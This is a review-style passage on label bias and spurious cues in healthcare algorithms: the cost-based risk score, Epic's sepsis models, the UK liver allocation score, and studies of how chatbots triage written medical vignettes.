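R is the risk score, Y is a measure of health in the year that the score was meant to predict, and E is the average. The researchers measured health mainly by counting active chronic illnesses. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 of these illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

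The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem was its label, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, spending in that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the algorithm's calibration by race against spending would have found little wrong.

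The scores could be fair on cost but unfair on illness because health systems spent an average of $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient with the same predicted cost as a White patient therefore tends to be sicker, and predicting cost more accurately would not change that.

All of these patients were insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. The type of spending also differed. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis, as one would expect if they often got treatment late.

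The researchers then estimated who would have qualified if the scores had reflected illness equally in both groups. They replaced a healthier White patient above the top-3% cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not raise it that much, because the swaps used each patient's actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict.

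### Choosing a different label

Predicting cost made some sense, because one aim of care management programmes is to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence suggests that care management doesn't reduce total spending. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

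To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest. The table shows those patients' share of the hospital's total spending and illness.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
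|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. A developer could have defended any of the three labels, but the Black share of the group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

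Doctors had the final say on enrolment and corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been about 18.3%. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training method but had the algorithm predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of future cost alone. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

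The manufacturer's check largely resolves the objection that the original data came from one hospital. The 84% measures a change in how scores match illness in existing records, so it does not show that any patient became healthier. The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy, since many people with abnormal blood results have no diagnosis on record, as Jeong and colleagues found in UK Biobank. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the illness count suggests, although the blood tests partly protect against this error.

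The researchers also point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Measuring illness more accurately doesn't test that assumption, and some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse.

Obermeyer's team could compare labels because it had data on patients' health as well as their costs. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, describe AEquity, a method for screening labels using a small sample. It estimates how much data a program needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the program needs very different amounts for Black and White patients labeled "high risk", the label may apply to different kinds of people in each group.

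The researchers tested the method on the health-cost example with 1,024 patients. The two groups differed significantly when high risk was defined by total or avoidable cost, but not when it was defined by the number of chronic illnesses. This agrees with the 2019 findings, but the researchers already knew the answer before running the test. The method would also miss a label that was equally wrong for both groups.

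### Why an extra feature can make a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of the true outcome. This matters because developers often give a model every feature they have, assuming it will ignore the useless ones.

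Their main example is arrests as a proxy for crime, but the reasoning also applies to medical costs. Suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year, and one lives much closer to good specialists. Easy access to care raises spending, so that patient was probably less ill than the other. One year's bill also includes one-off expenses, so access still helps predict the next bill, and easier access raises the prediction. A cost model that includes access would therefore rank the healthier patient higher. A model that leaves it out would rank the two equally, which is less accurate for cost but closer to the truth about illness.

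The general result compares two models trained on the proxy. One uses only the features X, and the other also uses an extra feature Z:

error with Z − error without Z ≥ −2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

"Error" is the average squared error in predicting the true outcome Y, and Ŷ is the prediction of the model that includes Z. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If sicker patients tend to get lower predictions than healthier patients with the same X, the covariance is negative and the right-hand side is positive, which means that adding Z made the model worse at predicting Y.

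Developers should leave out a single feature with a straight-line effect if, among otherwise similar patients, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. They can check the link to the proxy in their data. They usually have to judge the link to the true outcome from what they know about how patients get care, because they chose a proxy for lack of data on that outcome. This rule doesn't apply to all imperfect labels, since more features generally help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise.

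Caruana's advice to keep every suspicious feature during training is consistent with this rule, because he deletes the faulty terms from the finished model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes health record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to a company statement reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

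The first prominent independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model used records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

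When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases but raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, that works out to about 180 alerts, about 22 of them for patients with sepsis, while nearly 50 other patients had sepsis but no alert.

Hospital Pharmacy Europe wrongly reported the model's AUC of 0.63 as the share of sepsis cases it had identified, 63%. The model identified 33% of cases at this cut-off.

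### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic's figures were better because it defined sepsis differently. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria that also established when the sepsis began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but called a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful.

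The definition of sepsis certainly affects the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cull and colleagues that used billing codes to define sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model. Different hospitals could account for part of the gap between that figure and 0.63. But Dutta's team also scored a revised version of the model against three clinical definitions at the same hospitals, and the AUC still varied from 0.85 to 0.94.

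Michigan's definition was still better for testing an early warning. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis during the stay, but not when it started. An evaluation based on codes may therefore count a high score as a success even if the model produced it after treatment had begun.

### How orders and antibiotics give away the answer

In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives in the emergency department at noon. At 2:00 a doctor suspects a serious infection, orders a blood culture and a lactate test, and starts antibiotics. The orders enter her record immediately, and at 2:15 her score rises above the alert threshold. At 6:00 her kidneys begin to fail and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that measures from the formal onset would credit the model with almost four hours' warning, although her doctor had acted 15 minutes before the alert.

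The antibiotic order obviously leaks the doctor's suspicion. A test order can leak it too, even before the result comes back, because doctors mostly order lactate tests and blood cultures for patients who worry them.

In 2024 Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the original model for leaks of this kind. When they counted only the predictions it made before doctors began treating sepsis, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, according to Dutta and colleagues. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the original model's use of antibiotics as a predictor among several possible reasons for its poor performance elsewhere. Hospitals start antibiotics at different points, so a model that relies on them may not transfer well.

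The label has a related flaw that a stricter time limit cannot fix. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Someone whose sepsis every doctor missed counts as healthy, like the untreated children in the sepsis data that Wang and colleagues edited. If the model raised an alert for that patient, evaluators would record a false alarm. A warning would help these patients most, but the studies can't measure how well the model finds them.

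### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The revised model has performed much better than the first version in independent tests. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, where the AUC was 0.90 for the new model and 0.77 for the old one. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the revised model. They repeated the test using only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. To measure the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, they set the alert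 threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| Revised model | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, when the model was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
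| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The small drop between the first two rows is good evidence that the revised model doesn't depend on clinicians' orders the way the original did. The last row is less encouraging. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, so they left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

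Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that defined a case, which would make the model look more accurate. This effect was probably small, because the researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis and the older model had already been triggering alerts at all four sites.

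Dutta's team avoided that problem with a silent trial, in which the model scored patients in real time at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system but staff never saw the scores. The trial covered 198,494 encounters in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition and didn't fall when the researchers used only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate order.

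Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result could mean that the model still picks up some of the doctors' suspicion. However, by one measure, high scores also indicated sepsis more reliably, which suggests that the restriction changed the mix of patients as well. The same restriction lowered the AUC by no more than 0.02 at the four health systems in the other study.

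The headline AUC was also high largely because the trial included many patients who were unlikely to have sepsis. About 68% of the encounters in the silent trial were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model found 82% of cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

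The estimated workload also depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge a model once per patient, although it produces a new prediction every few minutes. For the revised model at Michigan, staff would have to check about 8 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis at any time during the stay, but 69 to find one who develops it within four hours. This difference in counting probably explains why Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported 109 patients per case for the original model, when a 12% success rate implies about eight.

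### Britain's liver allocation score

Since 2018 the British health service (NHS) has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adults get the first offer of most livers from dead donors. When a liver becomes available, a program predicts how long each patient on the waiting list would survive with it and without it, using 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. The score is the difference:

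benefit = predicted survival with the transplant − predicted survival without it

The patient with the highest liver score gets the first offer. The score uses predictions under each option, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, so it shows that this approach can also go wrong.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues tested the scheme's score on simulated patients. When they added liver cancer to a patient with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else, the patient became less likely to be offered a liver, because the score predicted longer survival without a transplant. With a small tumour, predicted survival roughly doubled.

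In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were also 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill.

The likely cause is that the score used separate formulas, based on different data, for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. If so, each formula could have been accurate for its own group, but comparing their results for the same person would make no sense. This resembles the asthma error, except that the groups may have differed in who joined the waiting list rather than in how doctors treated them.

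A reader's comment on that essay cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argue that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a good reason to give some of them lower priority, but it doesn't justify a formula that predicts a patient will live longer if they develop a tumour.

The NHS revised the score in 2022 to correct the bias against patients with cancer, but did not address a second problem, which affects younger patients. The score predicts survival over only five years, because longer follow-up data were not readily available. About 85% of patients survive that long after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is close to four and a half years for almost everyone. Differences in the score therefore come mostly from predicted survival without a transplant,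 and younger patients tend to survive longer without one.

Among patients assessed in Edinburgh, the score predicted a median survival without a transplant of 861 days for those aged 25 to 49 and 263 days for those aged 60 or over, although the two groups had equally severe liver disease. With a transplant, the figures were almost the same, at 1,573 and 1,599 days. The predicted gain from a transplant was therefore about 700 days for the younger patients and 1,300 for the older ones. But the formula leaves out survival after five years, and a successful transplant could give a 30-year-old several more decades.

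Five-year survival is a proxy label for lifetime survival. Unlike the cancer error, this problem can occur even when the predictions are correct. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant. A patient group warned the NHS in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the five-year limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients".

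According to TechInformed, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the new scheme the gap grew to more than 200 days. Doctors could not override the score, and patients had no way to appeal.

The scheme's developers defend its overall results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became similar across age groups. These results favour the score, especially for people who think a transplant system should above all prevent deaths on the waiting list.

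Deaths on the liver waiting list fell, but this doesn't show that the benefit formula was the cause. Before 2018, livers went to regional centres, which chose among their own patients. The score was introduced together with a national waiting list, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, better estimates of urgency, or both explain the improvement. The fall in deaths also doesn't show that livers go to the patients who would gain the most years of life, which was the original argument for predicting benefit.

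### What auditors could see

Auditors learned the most when they could see how an algorithm worked. Obermeyer's team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict, a level of access the team calls unusual. With only the scores and the health records, the team could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but it would have had to guess why. Epic shares full details of its revised sepsis model only with customers.

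Enough of the liver formula was public for Ewen Harrison, one of Attia's co-authors, and his team to build a web page that calculates the score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used it to work out how strongly her age counted against her, after the NHS had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the algorithm. But the cancer problem was not obvious from the published numbers in either formula, and researchers saw it only when they ran the same simulated patient through both.

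There is much less evidence about harm to patients. Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow the patients whom the algorithm passed over to see whether they got sicker. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study, by Cull and colleagues, that suggests Epic's sepsis model may have improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is looking harder for sepsis will also record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

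The liver audit came closest to measuring harm. It found that patients with cancer were removed from the list for death or deterioration at a 58% higher rate than patients without cancer. But cancer can make a person too ill for a transplant under any system. To attribute the extra removals to the score, researchers would need to know how many of the same patients would have received a liver in time under the old regional rules.

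## Tests of chatbot advice on written medical cases

The audits of hospital algorithms relied on records that linked each score to a patient. Such records rarely exist for chatbots, because people often consult them at home and usually nobody links the advice to what happened next. Researchers therefore write test cases, either invented or based on old ones, and check the chatbot's advice on them.

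### How the tests work

A researcher writes a short case, called a vignette. It might describe a man with asthma who is still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. Doctors decide in advance how urgently the patient needs care, usually with the help of published guidelines. The researcher then gives the vignette to the chatbot and compares its answer with the doctors' decision. The comparison is easy if the chatbot had to choose a level of care from a list. If it answered in its own words, a person or another model has to decide which level the chatbot recommended.

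A bad score shows that the advice was wrong by the doctors' standard, but the error may have come from missing knowledge or an omission rather than a spurious correlation. To show that the model relied on a spurious correlation, researchers have to change only an irrelevant detail, as in the skin-ink experiment.

Such a detail will probably change the advice sometimes, because an LLM learns which words tend to follow which. In medical writing, phrases like "alert" and "blood tests normal" often accompany mild illness, so a model could learn to follow them with reassurance without working out whether this patient is getting worse. Exam questions also contain cues. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Griot and colleagues in which models outscored physicians on questions about fictional medicine, where there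 was no real knowledge to draw on.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested it between 9 and 11 January and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They used 60 vignettes, made from 30 medical scenarios with two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs.

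The team ran every vignette in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the message included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently judged the correct level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They settled on one correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

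In the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the range and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of the cases that could wait for weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 65% to see a doctor but sent none to an emergency department. In 52% of the emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

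The last figure, which made the news, represents 33 of 64 answers, all about two patients. One had an asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement gives the results for each scenario, along with four classic emergencies that the team added after a reviewer questioned the small number of cases.

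| Emergency | Under-triaged, with findings | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate is 88% for asthma, 16% for ketoacidosis and 0% for the other four conditions, or 17% across all six. These rates don't measure how often it misses emergencies in real use, because the scenarios were not chosen to match the emergencies people ask about. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a much smaller comparison with the NHS's online symptom checker, shows how much the choice of cases matters. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five of its emergency patients to hospital, including one with sepsis and one with a blood clot in the lung.

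The 16 variants add little evidence either. In the published peer review file, a reviewer observed that most of the variations hardly affected the answers, so the model was not really "being stress tested 960 times". Sixteen near-copies of one asthma attack mainly show that the model makes the same mistake consistently. The four classic emergencies were also tested later, on 27 January, when OpenAI may already have changed the model.

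### "Speaking in full sentences"

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours. He could blow out air at only 62% of his personal best, his blood oxygen was a little low, and his carbon dioxide was slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues read this combination as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's answers often pointed out the danger, and one called the carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well". But several answers then treated it as reassuring that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and was not straining his neck muscles to breathe.

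The model may have let a reassuring phrase outweigh signs of danger, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Doctors ask whether an asthma patient can finish a sentence because the answer helps show how severe the attack is. The model may have given the phrase too much weight, which is a different fault from relying on an irrelevant detail, such as a ruler in a photograph. The chatbot's written explanation may also differ from what produced its choice. The team could have tested the phrase's effect by deleting it and checking whether the advice changed, but didn't.

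The ketoacidosis case comes closer to showing the effect of a misleading cue. Without blood results, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time. With results that confirmed the diagnosis, it didn't in 5 of 16 answers, and some explanations described normal potassium and creatinine as "reassuring". Those two results don't make it safe to delay care for ketoacidosis by a day or two. But the added results included alarming values too, so the experiment can't show which results lowered the urgency, and five answers about one patient are weak evidence.

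### Remarks, race and normal blood tests

The friend's remark is a fairer test because the team added it without changing the symptoms. In the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 answers without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). A friend's opinion contains almost no information about the illness, so the increase is good evidence that an irrelevant cue can change the advice.

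The practical importance of this effect is less clear. Of the 32 shifted answers with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. The paper's abstract attributes the effect to friends and relatives who played down the symptoms, and reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care. That was true of 21 of the 40 shifts, but the 40 include eight that happened without any remark. According to the paper's methods, some of the remarks were false alarms. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark than without one (13% against 18%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

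Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of these clear cases and White patients in 14.3%, but the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer errors for Black patients to 14 more. In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients, which is too few cases to support a conclusion either way. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which did find effects of race and sex in general-purpose LLMs. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that study recommended more urgent care for marginalised groups when the medical facts were the same. Because only the patient's group changed, that finding is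 evidence of a spurious correlation, though in the direction of too much care.

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. One scenario described a young man with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which are irrelevant to the risk of suicide.

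Further tests with scenarios about suicidal thoughts complicated this result, which would otherwise be the study's clearest example of a misleading cue. In one of the new scenarios the pattern reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 answers with medical findings and in 7 of 16 without. Across all seven scenarios, with two versions of each, it appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. Something other than the patient's danger was triggering the banner, and normal blood results can't be the whole explanation. The template for messages with findings also mentioned that the results had just arrived on the patient's online portal, which may have made the message look like a question about laboratory tests.

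### How the form of the question changes the answer

Ramaswamy's team instructed ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, choose one letter from A to D, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Patients would not type a prompt like this. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much of the 52% came from these instructions.

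They first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Had to answer with a letter | Answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

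Three of the models told the man to go to hospital when they answered in prose, but told him to wait when asked for a letter. The request for a letter has nothing to do with his lungs, so it was an irrelevant cue with a very large effect on those models' advice.

When the paper tested Ramaswamy's own asthma and ketoacidosis messages without test results, the models' relative performance reversed. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants of each case. Claude Opus, which had been perfect before, chose it in 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. These results count against the conclusion that the letters caused the failures and that ChatGPT Health is safer than it looked, which is roughly what an earlier version of the paper argued.

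The team then ran a closer replication with the basic variant of all 60 original vignettes, testing six models twice each. One format used the original prompt word for word. Other formats included a rewrite in ordinary patient language, which the model answered freely or with a single letter. A doctor checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency. The table covers the four emergency vignettes that the 52% figure came from. Ranges mark disagreements between the two models that scored the free answers.

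| Sent to the emergency department | Original prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

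This time the free answers scored worst, mostly because the four-level scale has no level for seeing a doctor today. For the ketoacidosis patient without blood results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, seeing a doctor today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scorers recorded this as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as a missed emergency. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers, one for each condition, thought both were safe and the lower level was appropriate.

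Ramaswamy's 52% and the replication's 17%, 50% and 21% all come from the same four vignettes about two illnesses. None is a stable rate, because they change with the wording of the message, the form of the answer and the person or model that scores it. The standard for a correct answer is also in doubt, because the reviewing doctor didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The replication also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the researchers' region. In Ramaswamy's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four vignettes in their basic variant, so 25% is a fairer figure than 52% to compare with the replication's results.

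In every format, however, all six models usually did not advise the asthma patient without measurements to go straight to an emergency department. The doctors in the two studies disagreed about whether this was a dangerous error or reasonable advice.

The replication also has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so a difference in scores could come from a change in the advice, a change in how it was scored, or both. The first asthma experiment has less of this problem, because a prose answer recommending emergency care and a letter meaning "within 24–48 hours" are plainly different advice. People seldom ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter, but software that sorts patients' messages into categories may do something very similar.

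### Where in the model the format matters

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined the internal numbers of three small models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave each model the same 60 cases with and without the instruction to choose a letter.

The format made little difference while the models processed the description of the patient. In both formats, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could separate emergencies from other cases with an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00. Just before a model produced its letter, however, the internal signals that the researchers had identified as medical were inactive. In both Gemma models, more than 91% of the measurable direct influence at that point came from signals that responded to the answer instructions.

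So the model had the information about urgency, and the error seems to arise when it turns that information into an answer letter. This fits the behaviour of the larger models, but it is far from a full explanation. The team followed only three medical signals in each layer, and information about the patient could have affected the answer in ways the method doesn't measure. Free answers were also 17 percentage points more accurate than letters in the smallest model, but less accurate in the other two.

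### The replies from OpenAI and from the researchers

Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. The replication supports the objection about typical use, but OpenAI's statement gave no figures to show that typical use is safer.

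A reviewer had already raised a similar objection and suggested letting the model reply freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the fixed format made the answers reproducible and easy to score, confirmed that they had tried no other wording, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argue that tidy vignettes make the test easier, since real patients leave out symptoms. This is only partly right, because real patients can also answer questions, and the prompt didn't allow the chatbot to ask any.

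OpenAI has since changed the product. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) covers Health in ChatGPT, which the company announced in July. The January figures are for an early version that ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini. Mount Sinai's researchers plan to test later versions.

### Fixing on the first complaint

An emergency department nurse learns about a patient gradually. Srirag and colleagues imitated this with 475 nurse-patient conversations. LLMs wrote 425 of them from real emergency department records, and two experienced clinicians wrote the other 50. Six models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, and again at four later points.

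The researchers scored agreement with the correct level using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a complete written record. They all scored lower when given the conversations, and giving them more of the conversation improved their scores little or not at all.

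To find out why, the team edited the conversations. Deleting the first four turns changed the scores at every later point, but deleting stretches from the middle barely changed them, although those stretches contained symptoms, history and vital signs. When the team moved the opening complaint to the end, the scores returned to normal only once the models reached it.

This is a shortcut in the sense used for images. Unlike a metal token, the complaint that brings somebody to hospital does carry information about urgency. But it is the easiest part of the conversation to match to an urgency level, and the models used it in place of the evidence that followed. This is most dangerous for a patient whose illness sounds minor at first.

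Two of the models could list warning signs from the later turns, and they listed more for the most urgent patients, so the models had not simply overlooked those turns. Yet in the four models where it could be measured, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. Turning on step-by-step reasoning helped one small model slightly and did not improve most of the others.

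Three expert clinicians then rated 50 of the LLM-written conversations. Both the clinicians and the models could wait for more information before committing to an answer. The clinicians waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high for a task on which nurses often disagree. An LLM wrote each conversation from a case with a known urgency level, so it may have made the answer more obvious than a real patient would. That would make the models' poor results more serious, but the gap between models and clinicians might also be different in a real waiting room.

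### Advice that comes too early

Some failures involve no misleading cue. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on messages in which patients reveal their symptoms in up to three stages. After each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. When the right response was to ask, only 33.5% of answers did so, even though the prompt told the models to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next.

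Hua and colleagues give the example of a person who writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT told the person to lie down and sip water, listed about a dozen symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, and put its questions at the end. Hua and colleagues think the questions should have come first, because a dizzy reader may not read to the end.

This is an incomplete or badly ordered answer, with no sign that a spurious correlation caused it. The study also relied heavily on one model, GPT-5.5, which turned the source material into staged messages that people then reviewed, and classified each answer by the action it recommended.

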